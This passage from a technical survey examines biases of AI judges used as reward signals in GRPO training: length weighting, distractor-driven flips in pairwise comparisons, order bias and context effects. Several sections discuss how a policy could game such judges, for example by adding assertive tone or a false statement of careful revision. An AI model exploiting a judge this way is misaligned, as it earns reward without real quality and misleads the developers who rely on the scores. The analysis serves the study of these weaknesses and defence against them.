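This is generally not zero. A positive c pushes the policy toward a higher average of 1/T, and so toward shorter answers. As with capped probability ratios, subtracting the prompt's group average prevents this push.

Some newer methods sample only one answer per prompt and subtract the average reward over a batch of different prompts. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) shows that a constant offset in the rewards still cancels, but one that varies between prompts can change the update. A judge that is lenient on some prompts and strict on others could therefore affect what the policy learns about length.

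### Dr. GRPO and later corrections

In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues identified the length weighting as a problem. The answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, had grown longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was developing reasoning skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that the weighting might explain some of the growth. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of each answer's own length. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

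An experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a program checking the final answers. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the rewards had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter on the test problems, while accuracy stayed similar. The experiment involved no AI judge, so judge bias can't explain the difference. But it changed both divisions at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

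Liu, Chen and colleagues also found length weighting in five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds. Developers can now choose the two corrections separately. *ENIGMA* (2025), for instance, uses a constant length but still divides by the group's standard deviation. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "GRPO" alone which length effect to expect.

With a constant length, every token in a group counts equally, and long answers have more total influence because they contain more tokens. *Cliff* (2026), which describes a method for training on the first mistake in a solution, derives the resulting pressure on length. It adds up the pushes toward continuing an answer and subtracts those toward ending it. For right-or-wrong rewards, the result is

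G·σ·(average length of right answers − average length of wrong answers)

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The policy gets a push toward longer answers only if right answers are longer than wrong ones. *Cliff* concludes that the policy can't exploit length under these conditions.

A biased judge removes this safeguard. For judge scores, the same calculation gives the sum of each answer's advantage times its length. The four answers in the previous section had qualities of 5, 6, 7 and 6, and lengths of 300, 100, 100 and 300 words. If words stand in for tokens, the true qualities give a sum of −283, which favors shorter answers. Scores from the judge that adds a point per 100 words give +283, which favors longer answers.

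*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that weighting all tokens equally lets long answers dominate the loss. Huang and colleagues call a related problem sign-length coupling. If wrong answers are on average twice as long as right ones, the negative side of the update gets twice the weight of the positive side. They correct this by averaging over tokens separately for answers with positive and negative advantages, then weighting each average by the number of answers in it.

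Huang and colleagues compared this balanced version with averaging per answer and averaging over all tokens, using two models and two sets of mathematics problems. Balanced averaging had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings. In one of those three, it reached 47.0%, compared with 44.8% for per-answer averaging and 43.6% for token averaging. In the other two, it led the next-best method by only about 0.3 percentage points. Neither per-answer nor token averaging was consistently better than the other.

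The disagreement comes partly from two meanings of "bias." Liu, Chen and colleagues call an update biased if it departs from the gradient of the expected reward. That gradient sums the contributions of all tokens, so longer answers influence it more. Huang and colleagues call this unequal influence a bias.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no weighting can solve the problem while answers differ in length. They compare a right answer of 50 tokens with a wrong one of 500. Dividing by length gives each token of the short answer ten times the weight, while not dividing gives the long answer a much larger total. Their method, EqLen, instead creates pairs of equal length:

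1. The policy writes two answers in parallel.
2. When one ends, the method cuts the other at the same length and trains on the pair.
3. The unfinished answer becomes the starting point for two new continuations, and the process repeats. The update skips the tokens that the continuations inherit.

EqLen beat the strongest alternative by 5.4 percentage points on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, but it wouldn't necessarily correct a judge's preference for length. It gives a segment that was cut short the highest reward among that segment's later continuations. Those continuations are longer than the finished answer in the pair, so a judge that favors length could still favor them. Taking the highest of several noisy scores would also tend to select one that is too high.

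The conflict is hard to avoid because the correct gradient weights every token equally, while giving every answer equal influence requires weights that depend on the answer's length. Ding and colleagues later proved a theorem about when a gradient can be both correct and neutral toward length. Schwab notes that their result depends on explicit assumptions about which policies a model can represent, and that a biased update can still improve performance.

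Schwab also gives an example in which length weighting makes performance worse. A policy gives a wrong answer of 100 steps 10% of the time, a right answer of 1 step 10% of the time and a right answer of 100 steps 80% of the time. The weighted update strongly favors the one-step answer, mostly by taking probability from the longer right answer, and also makes the wrong answer more likely. With these probabilities, performance gets worse only if the short answer is at least about 33 times shorter than the others. In a separate simulation, performance under length-weighted training fell at first but eventually overtook that of the unweighted version.

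### Finding out why answers grow

If answers grow longer during a run with an AI judge, that alone therefore does not show that the judge favors length. The algorithm may be lengthening below-average answers, or longer answers may really be better. *What Broke & Why* describes two runs with the same data, rewards and settings except for how they averaged the loss. One drifted toward concise answers and the other toward rambling ones.

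Rewards can also change the length of a policy's answers on their own, so a change in length doesn't mean that the policy has found a more correct length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies on scores from a fixed critic model and varied how strongly it corrected those scores for length. Without the correction, the scores favored short answers, and the policy's answers became 35% shorter. With increasingly strong corrections, their length changed by −4%, +13% and +34%.

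The most direct test is to train twice with the same judge and prompts, once with GRPO's length weighting and once with a constant length in its place. If responses stop getting longer in the second run, the weighting was probably responsible. If they still get longer, the judge is a more likely cause, and comparing its scores for long and short answers of equal quality can show whether it favors length.

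Random rewards are a less useful control for this purpose. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained a mathematics model with random rewards and found that algorithms with unbiased gradients left its performance unchanged. They also present evidence that clipping and normalization in PPO and GRPO can cause unexpected changes. But when rewards are unrelated to the answers, short answers get positive and negative advantages equally often, so the effects of length weighting cancel on average. Answers could therefore stay the same length in a run with random rewards even if the same algorithm would make bad answers longer with a real judge.

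## Are AI judges less biased when they compare answers than when they score them?

Group normalization leaves a judge's preference for length or tone in place and can enlarge it. In the most direct tests, irrelevant features sway judges more when they compare answers than when they score them, even though seeing two answers side by side might help a judge detect that one is merely longer. Yet comparing also makes judges more accurate on many ordinary pairs.

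### Adding an irrelevant feature

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to add "distractors", which are features unrelated to the quality the judge was assessing. Assertive rewrites sounded confident and authoritative, prolix ones used denser, more elaborate language, and sycophantic ones were exceptionally polite and accommodating. The researchers instructed the model to keep every fact and figure, including any mistakes.

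The judges were four open-weight models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 72 billion. When comparing, a judge could choose either answer or a tie. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the probabilities from the two runs to reduce order bias. When scoring, it rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers used the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

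One experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Alpaca-13B. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, rewrote only the losing one, and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the rewritten answer won.

| Judge | Flips with absolute scoring | Flips with pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
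| Llama 3.3, 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared answers and 9% when they gave absolute scores. The three distractors had nearly equal effects. Larger judges were not consistently harder to distract. In comparisons, the larger Qwen flipped less often than the smaller one, but the larger Llama flipped more often.

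Some of these flips may have been justified. OpenAI's o3-mini, which rewrote the answers, is a much stronger model than most of those that originally wrote them. It could have made a weak answer clearer while changing only its tone. The more accurate protocol would then flip more often because it would detect more real improvements. The experiment didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have helped measure this effect.

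A second dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, avoids most of this problem. Each of its 400 prompts combines a question with three formatting rules, such as a required number of paragraphs or certain keywords. The judge had only to assess whether an answer followed the rules, which a program could check, and was told to ignore length. Both the original and rewritten answers followed every rule, so the correct verdict was a tie. Depending on the judge, the two answers received the same absolute score in 85–93% of cases but tied in only 2–7% of comparisons. The comparisons also favored the rewritten answers. Assertiveness swayed the larger judges most, while the smaller ones often preferred wordiness.

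Tripathi and colleagues then compared an answer that followed all three rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made the rule-breaking answer more assertive. Without the assertive tone, both pairwise comparison and absolute scoring usually identified the better answer. With it, pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of absolute scoring barely changed. These results are hard to attribute to real improvements from the rewriting, since the program had established which answer was better.

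Exploiting this weakness could improve a language model's ranking. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons. The ranking based on scores changed less.

### Judges that notice a flaw and ignore it

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already found a similar weakness in OpenAI judges. They tested judges on two sets of answer pairs for which people had marked the better answer. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench, and the 319 adversarial pairs came from the LLMBar benchmark. In each adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction, while the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with people.

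| Judge | Adversarial pairs, scoring | Adversarial pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

All four judges were more accurate when scoring answers than when comparing them on the adversarial pairs, but the reverse was true on the ordinary pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on only 36% of the adversarial pairs, where guessing would be right on half, so it usually preferred the deceptive answer. The advantage of scoring on these pairs was 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o.

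The results for the two sets of pairs aren't fully comparable, because the researchers used probability-weighted scores for the adversarial pairs and unweighted scores for the ordinary ones. Unweighted scores tie more often, which may partly explain why scoring did poorly on the ordinary pairs.

To find out why comparing failed, Jeong and colleagues had a judge describe the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge accurately described the worse answer's flaws but chose it anyway. In one example, it preferred a catchier headline after noting that it might be exaggerated. The researchers suggest that a direct comparison draws attention to surface differences, as when a job interviewer favors the more fluent speaker over the candidate with better technical skills.

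Their remedy, PREPAIR, separates the analysis from the comparison:

1. The judge analyzes each answer without seeing the other.
2. It then receives both answers with their analyses and chooses the better one.

On the adversarial pairs, PREPAIR raised the pairwise accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 36.1% to 54.2% and that of GPT-4o mini from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 gained 3 points and GPT-4o only 0.3. When GPT-4o mini wrote the same kind of analyses while seeing both answers, its accuracy rose to just 68.7%, so most of its gain came from analyzing the answers separately. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 by about 3 points each, though both remained more accurate than when they scored answers.

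PREPAIR needs an extra call to the judge to analyze each answer, but the judge can reuse that analysis in every comparison that includes the answer. A group of 8 answers needs 8 analyses in addition to the 28 comparisons.

Another approach is to train the judge. *FairJudge* (2026) has a judge score and compare the same answers, and rewards it when the results are consistent. But a judge could also earn this reward by favoring assertive answers in both cases.

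### Winners with nearly equal scores

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how stable comparisons are when two answers are about equally good. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. The figure was above 20% for 28% of the questions and reached 56% in the worst case, which is possible because a judge could also declare a tie.

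The same judges scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can produce an apparent winner even when the judge has little or no preference.

Nothing about the answers changed between trials, so the 13.6% measures the judge's inconsistency, whereas the flips Tripathi and colleagues found measure a judge's response to a distractor. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers, so order bias may have caused some of the flips. Turning off random sampling reduced the flip rates to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

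Even with random sampling, the judges chose the same answer almost every time on most questions, despite nearly equal scores. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The judges may have noticed a real difference that the scores didn't reflect, or they may have consistently preferred one answer's style. The study has no human judgments of these answers to distinguish these explanations. Both answers also averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for their scores to differ.

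The scores were also noisy. Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of their variance to differences between repeated scores of the same answer, and reports a margin of error of about 1.2 points for a single score. If one answer gets an 8 and another gets a 9 in a single run, that is therefore weak evidence that the second answer is better.

### Where comparing is more accurate

The best case for comparing answers comes from pairs that really differ. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) tested two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a program tries to land a spacecraft on a pad. Yu chose 279 moments from the simulated flights and wrote 2,046 descriptions of how different attempts continued from them, with several for each moment. The judges scored each description from 0 to 10, compared some of them in pairs, and ranked all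 those that started from the same moment. For the pairs and rankings, they saw the descriptions in two different orders.

The simulation's own reward determined which attempt was better. The table shows how often each protocol put two attempts in the right order, with a tie counted as half right. The last two columns give the advantage over scoring in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

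| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing | Ranking minus scoring | Comparing minus scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | +7.2 (5.5 to 9.0) | +8.2 (5.3 to 11.2) |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | +10.5 (8.5 to 12.5) | +9.9 (6.2 to 13.6) |

Scoring and ranking covered 6,792 pairs, and direct comparison covered 823. Ranking and direct comparison both clearly beat scoring. The stronger judge was better at ranking but worse at scoring, because it used the scale unevenly. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, and its scores tied in half of its pairs, compared with 47% for Flash-Lite.

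We can roughly estimate the effect of these ties from the published figures. If half of Flash's pairs tied and its overall accuracy was 55.3%, it was right on about 61% of the pairs that didn't tie. The same calculation gives about 63% for Flash-Lite. If the judges had been as accurate on the tied pairs as on the others, the gap between scoring and ranking would have shrunk by about half for Flash and mostly closed for Flash-Lite. This probably overstates the effect of ties, since the tied attempts were probably harder to tell apart.

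All the accuracies are modest, partly because the simulation's reward didn't quite match the goal that Yu gave the judges. When one lander had crashed and the other hadn't, both judges almost always ranked them correctly. The judges did much worse when one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In most of those timeouts, the lander was standing still on the pad, but its engines were still firing slightly, so the simulation withheld the landing bonus. For attempts with nearly equal rewards, every protocol's accuracy was close to chance.

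Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that comparing had a larger advantage when GPT-5 was the judge. Across 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-5 gave ties on 59.8% of pairs when scoring and 3.9% when comparing. With a tie counted as half right, it agreed with reference ratings on 60.5% of pairs when scoring and 80.6% when comparing.

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although one had a higher reference rating. When it compared those answers directly, it chose the higher-rated one 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the gap in reference ratings was small to 94.1% when it was large. So GPT-5 could recognize many differences that did not appear in its scores.

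That advantage disappeared when Landesberg asked for the best of four answers. With GPT-5, scoring each answer achieved 79.8% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while comparing all six pairs achieved 68.6%. With GPT-4.1 mini, scoring achieved 26.2% and comparing achieved 12.3%. The GPT-5 test used only 40 prompts and the GPT-4.1 mini test only 100, but both resemble group training more closely than tests of isolated pairs do.

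Comparing also makes judges agree more with one another, though they can agree because they share a bias. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how reliably a single judge could distinguish better language models from worse ones if it had unlimited questions. When judges scored answers to MT-Bench questions, the estimate was 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 with nine judges, and 0.80 with the six most recent. Comparing each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model raised the estimate to 0.99, although this figure is based on just 11 models.

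### Accuracy and resistance to distraction

A judge's accuracy is how often it picks the better of two answers. Its resistance to distraction is how rarely an irrelevant feature changes its verdict. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would be completely resistant to distraction, but its accuracy would be no better than chance.

The earlier decomposition shows why one protocol can be more accurate but less resistant to bias. Ignoring noise, the gap between two scores combines a difference in quality with a difference in bias. Whole-number scores hide many small differences of both kinds, and comparisons reveal more of them. Suppose one answer is 0.3 points better than another. A judge that scores both answers 6 misses the difference, but might detect it when comparing them. If the answers are equally good and the judge favors one by 0.3 points because of its length, equal scores are correct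 and comparing them produces a false winner.

Tripathi and colleagues matched answers for quality, so a tie is correct and any consistent preference is an error. Most of the pairs that Yu and Landesberg used differ in quality, and a tie on those pairs misses the difference. The tendency of scores to tie therefore helps scoring in the first kind of test and hurts it in the second.

Ties can't explain all the differences between scoring and comparing. Jeong and colleagues used weighted scores, which rarely tie, on their adversarial pairs. Scoring still beat comparing, which suggests that seeing an attractive rival answer made the judges give more weight to surface features. Comparing can also improve accuracy in ways other than reducing ties. GPT-5 agreed with Landesberg's reference ratings on 75.2% of the pairs that its scores didn't tie and 81.1% of the pairs that its comparisons didn't tie,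 even though the second group included many close pairs that scoring had tied.

Comparing therefore works better when answers differ mostly in quality, and scoring works better when they differ mostly in style. In GRPO, one policy writes all the answers in a group, so they may often be close in quality, as in the matched-answer test. But they will usually differ less in style than an ordinary answer and one that a model has deliberately rewritten.

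### Old judges and newer ones

The evidence that comparing makes judges more distractible comes mostly from old models. Tripathi and colleagues used four judges from late 2024, and Jeong and colleagues used judges from 2024 or earlier. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models because these had a strong order bias and the researchers couldn't get the probabilities they needed. The judges they did use gave verdicts without reasoning first. The evidence that comparing is more accurate comes partly from newer judges, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

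Current judges may therefore be harder to distract. GPT-4o's small gap on adversarial pairs suggests this, but size had no consistent effect among the Llama and Qwen judges. Reasoning before the verdict wouldn't necessarily help. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-4o mini to explain itself first lowered its pairwise accuracy on adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 63.0%. Models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

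*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), the closest test with newer models, studied six judges of speech quality, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers made a recording 6 decibels louder without changing anything else. All five judges that could compare recordings favored the louder version, preferring it 57.8% of the time on average, with a tie counted as half. Their scores did not consistently favor it, and one judge gave both versions identical scores but preferred the louder one in a comparison.

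Wording had a stronger effect. When two recordings expressed the same meaning but one used richer language, the judges preferred the richer version 70.7% of the time. Human listeners preferred it only 54.7% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance. When the judges scored the recordings instead, they again showed no consistent preference. But scoring didn't remove every bias. A recording's emotional tone significantly affected the scores from four of the five judges that could score recordings.

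Newer judges of text can still be distracted by features such as length and language when they compare answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although some of the longer summaries may have been better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, and found that most favored English answers over answers in other languages, whether or not the English answer was correct. Neither study had the same judges score the answers separately, so neither shows whether scoring would have reduced the bias. None of the works cited here uses a judge released in 2026 to repeat the experiments of Tripathi and colleagues on text.

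### Does the 9% carry over to training?

A distractor may affect more than 9% of absolute scores, even though the flip rate is 9%. A score change smaller than the gap between two answers' scores leaves the winner the same, but it still changes the rewards.

Such changes are common. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, seven judges scored answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, with and without surface cues. Favorable cues raised scores by an average of between 0.02 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.24 points for Llama 3.1 8B, excluding two supposedly favorable cues that lowered scores. Unfavorable cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points. The effect also depended on the cue. Llama 3.1 8B scored an answer about 0.16 points higher when it included a few extra phrases, and about 0.78 points higher when it included a statement that someone had carefully revised it. A policy could easily learn to add such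 a statement.

Suppose a judge gives assertive answers an extra 0.1 points. One group contains two plain and two assertive answers, all with a quality of 6. A second group contains a plain and an assertive answer of quality 5, and a plain and an assertive answer of quality 7. Suppose also that a pairwise judge picks the better answer when quality differs and the assertive one when it doesn't, and that two equally good answers in the same style tie. GRPO then gives these advantages:

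| Reward | Quality 6: plain, assertive | Quality 5: plain, assertive | Quality 7: plain, assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number score | 0, 0 | −1.00, −1.00 | +1.00, +1.00 |
| Probability-weighted score | −1.00, +1.00 | −1.05, −0.95 | +0.95, +1.05 |
| Win rate | −1.00, +1.00 | −1.34, −0.45 | +0.45, +1.34 |

When answers vary in quality, assertiveness raises an answer's advantage by only 0.1 with weighted scores, compared with 0.89 with win rates. When all the answers are equally good, weighted scores no longer limit the bias, because dividing by the standard deviation turns the 0.1-point difference into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as those from win rates. A judge with weighted scores could therefore look much more robust than a pairwise judge in a test that counts flips, yet reward assertiveness just as strongly in groups of equally good answers.

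Only the whole-number scores are unaffected by assertiveness in this example. Tripathi and colleagues report tie rates of 85–93%, which also suggest some kind of rounding, because two probability-weighted averages would almost never be identical. Developers who train with weighted scores to avoid ties, as Liu and colleagues did, would lose this protection against assertiveness bias.

Rounding doesn't remove the bias over a long run either. If the judge's unrounded scores are spread evenly, an extra 0.1 points pushes about one answer in ten past a rounding boundary and raises its score by a full point, so the average bonus is still 0.1 points. Assertiveness would go unrewarded in most groups of equally good answers but receive a large reward in some.

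None of this shows that comparing would be safer, but it does mean that the ratio of 35% to 9% doesn't predict how much more a policy would exploit a pairwise judge. The amount of exploitation depends on how often the policy's answers are nearly equal, how much their style varies, and how the developers turn judgments into rewards. Tripathi and colleagues didn't train a policy, so they didn't measure this.

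A small experiment by Yu shows that a judge can do well on a test and still fail as a training signal. Yu added a requirement to LunarLander that the spacecraft finish on the left half of the pad, and used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rankings as the only training signal. Before training, the judge had correctly preferred a landing on the left in 98% of test pairs. Yet in all five runs, the policy still crashed every time at the end of training. Early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, and the descriptions didn't include the speed or leg contact that the judge needed to tell a near-landing from a violent impact.

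With that information added, the policy learned to finish on the left in all five runs. But it landed in only 27% of attempts, compared with 92% when trained on error-free comparisons. On pairs of nearly equal crashes, the judge was right 53% of the time. The original test had used successful landings, which the policy couldn't yet produce.

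## What biases appear only when the judge sees several answers together?

A judge that compares answers can make errors that it can't make when scoring one answer at a time. Its verdict can depend on the order of the answers and on which other answers it sees. It can also contradict itself by preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Batch ranking systems already used for training are exposed to some of these errors.

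### How large is order bias?

The usual test for order bias is to show a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. An unbiased judge picks the same answer both times. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries this way. When they had to name a winner, they contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times on between 24% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers that contained advertising, and 31% of their verdicts changed when the order was swapped. Contradictions can be more frequent with long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset.

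These rates include some random noise, because a judge that guesses will often contradict itself. Counting how often a judge picks the first answer overall isolates the systematic part. A judge with no order bias should pick it half the time if it sees every pair in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) applied this measure to 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.2 percentage points away from half, while Qwen3 8B was 19 points away. Stronger models generally had less order bias, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were at least 5 points away.

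A judge's order bias can run almost entirely in one direction. On pairs of summaries where Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position in both orders, it chose the second 794 times and the first once, according to *BayesJudge* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second 68 times and the first 38 times.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) grouped pairs of texts by the gap in their human ratings and found that order matters most when the two are about equally good. Answers in a GRPO group may often be close in quality, so order bias could be worse in training than in a benchmark that compares very different models.

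There is less evidence on longer lists. Wang and colleagues, in their work on judgment distributions, found that GPT-4o tended to favor earlier answers in every format they tried, including lists. *Ranked by Position* (2026) studied a language model that recommends films. Moving one irrelevant film through the list, with the other films unchanged, shifted its average rank by up to 3.09 places. The film ranked best when placed shortly after the start, and worse when placed first or last. Recommending films differs from judging answers, but this result shows that order bias in a list may not simply favor one end.

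A judge that scores one answer at a time can't be biased by the order of answers, but the order of the entries in its scoring rubric can affect its scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings based on a fixed rubric order with rankings based on a balanced mix of orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, the top answer differed in 21–38% of cases. The effect therefore varied between answers, so subtracting the group average would not remove it.

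### Judging both orders, shuffling and training

The most direct remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adopted this protocol after three small judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 25–76% of pairs. Suppose answer A is 0.3 points better than answer B, and the judge adds 0.5 points to whichever answer comes first. A then leads by 0.8 points when it comes first and trails by 0.2 when it comes second. If the judge reports only a winner, the two verdicts contradict each other and the pair becomes a tie. If it also reports the margin, averaging +0.8 and −0.2 gives the true difference of +0.3.

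Judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of comparisons. For batch ranking, covering every order is impossible in practice, since 8 answers have 40,320 possible orders. Rotating the list so that each answer appears once in each position takes 8 calls to the judge, each with all 8 answers.

The training software can shuffle the answers before each call, which takes almost no computation. Shuffling doesn't make individual judgments fairer, but on average it gives every type of answer the favored position equally often.

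A third approach is to train the judge to ignore order. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, do this with a version of GRPO called EIS-GRPO, short for equivalent initial state GRPO. Here the model in training is the judge itself. Each training example is a pair of answers, one correct and one incorrect:

1. The judge evaluates the pair 16 times with the correct answer first and 16 times with it second. Each time, it writes a critique and a verdict.
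2. A verdict earns 1 point if it picks the correct answer. The judge also gains or loses half a point for its formatting.
3. The algorithm computes a global advantage, which measures each reward against all 32, and a local advantage, which measures it against the 16 from the same order.
4. It adds the two advantages and updates the judge.

The global advantage matters most when the order bias is extreme. A judge that always picks the first answer is right all 16 times in one order and wrong all 16 times in the other. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders as separate prompts, and because the results don't vary within either one, it gives the judge no training signal. The global advantage is computed across all 32 attempts, so correct verdicts get +1 and wrong ones get −1. Training therefore discourages the judge from picking the first answer when it is wrong.

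Xu and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter judge and tested it on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs. In this table, consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and accuracy is the share on which it picks the correct answer both times.

| Training | Consistency | Accuracy | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.9% | 49.1% | – |
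| GRPO, one order per pair | 73.4% | 52.0% | 1 |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 77.7% | 51.7% | 2 |
| Global advantage only | 69.4% | 49.1% | 1 |
| EIS-GRPO | 81.1% | 56.9% | 1 |

EIS-GRPO also came first on a larger set of 1,483 pairs. It takes no longer than ordinary GRPO, but it needs training pairs with a known correct answer. Xu and colleagues used about 10,000, drawn from mathematics and logical reading problems. Training on these pairs lowered the judge's accuracy from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open-ended questions. Developers most need AI judges for tasks like these. The trained judge still contradicted itself on 19% of the JudgeBench pairs, so it would benefit from shuffling too.

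### When order bias is only noise

Order bias adds one more term to the earlier decomposition of a judge's score:

r_i = q_i + c(x) + b·z_i + p(k_i) + e_i

Here k_i is the position of answer i in the judge's prompt, and p(k_i) is the number of points the judge adds for that position. If the order is random, every answer gets the same position bonus on average, so over many groups the bias acts as noise and favors no feature of the answers.

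A policy's answers to a prompt can be in random order even without shuffling. The policy samples them independently, so the first is no more likely to be long or flattering than the last. This holds as long as the software keeps the answers in the order it requested them.

The bias becomes systematic if the software sorts the answers by something related to their content. For example, a program that generates answers in parallel may list them in the order they finish, and short answers usually finish first. Suppose four equally good answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the judge adds 0.1 points for each later position. In finishing order, they score 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the policy learns to write longer answers even though the judge has no preference for length. A judge that favors early positions would teach it to write shorter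 ones. This is reasoning from the algebra, and none of the works cited here tests it in training.

Running the judge several times doesn't correct for position bias if the answers stay in the same order. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles that runs its judge three times on the same candidate solutions, always in the same order. The paper lists the fixed order as a limitation and suggests shuffling the candidates between runs.

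Order bias makes judgments less informative even when it only adds noise. Suppose one answer would win 73% of its comparisons with another if order didn't matter, a lead of 1 in log-odds. If coming first adds 2 to an answer's log-odds, the better answer wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, or 61% overall. It still wins most comparisons, but the policy needs more of them to learn which answer is better. In a similar example in *OSCAR* (2026), a statistical model that ignores order underestimates a judge's sensitivity to quality by almost half.

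When all the answers are equally good, dividing by the standard deviation turns this noise into full-size advantages. Shuffling randomizes the direction of these advantages but doesn't shrink them.

### How one answer affects the scores of others

A judge that sees several answers together may show a context effect, rating one answer differently because of the others. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had judges rate the same answers with and without other models' answers in view. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini and two other judges rated an answer lower when the other answers were correct than when they were wrong, while Mistral 7B rated it higher.

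Group normalization removes the simplest kind of context effect. Suppose that a judge lowers each answer's score by γ times the average quality of the other answers in the group. The score of answer i is then

r_i = (1 + γ/(G−1))·q_i − γ·G·mean(q)/(G−1)

The last term is the same for every answer, so subtracting the group average removes it. The factor in front of q_i widens all the gaps between answers by the same proportion, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels this widening. If γ is 0.3, qualities of 5, 6, 7 and 6 become scores of 3.1, 4.2, 5.3 and 4.2, which produce the same advantages as the original qualities.

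Context effects do more harm when they change some answers' scores more than others. A third answer that cites its sources might make a judge notice that answer B has none, which lowers B's score but not A's and could reverse their order. In an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues looked for such reversals by having two Llama 3 judges rank three answers, then replacing the third answer and asking again. The order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When the third answer came before A and B in the prompt, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. Some of these reversals may be random, and the researchers don't report how often the order reverses when a judge ranks the same three answers twice.

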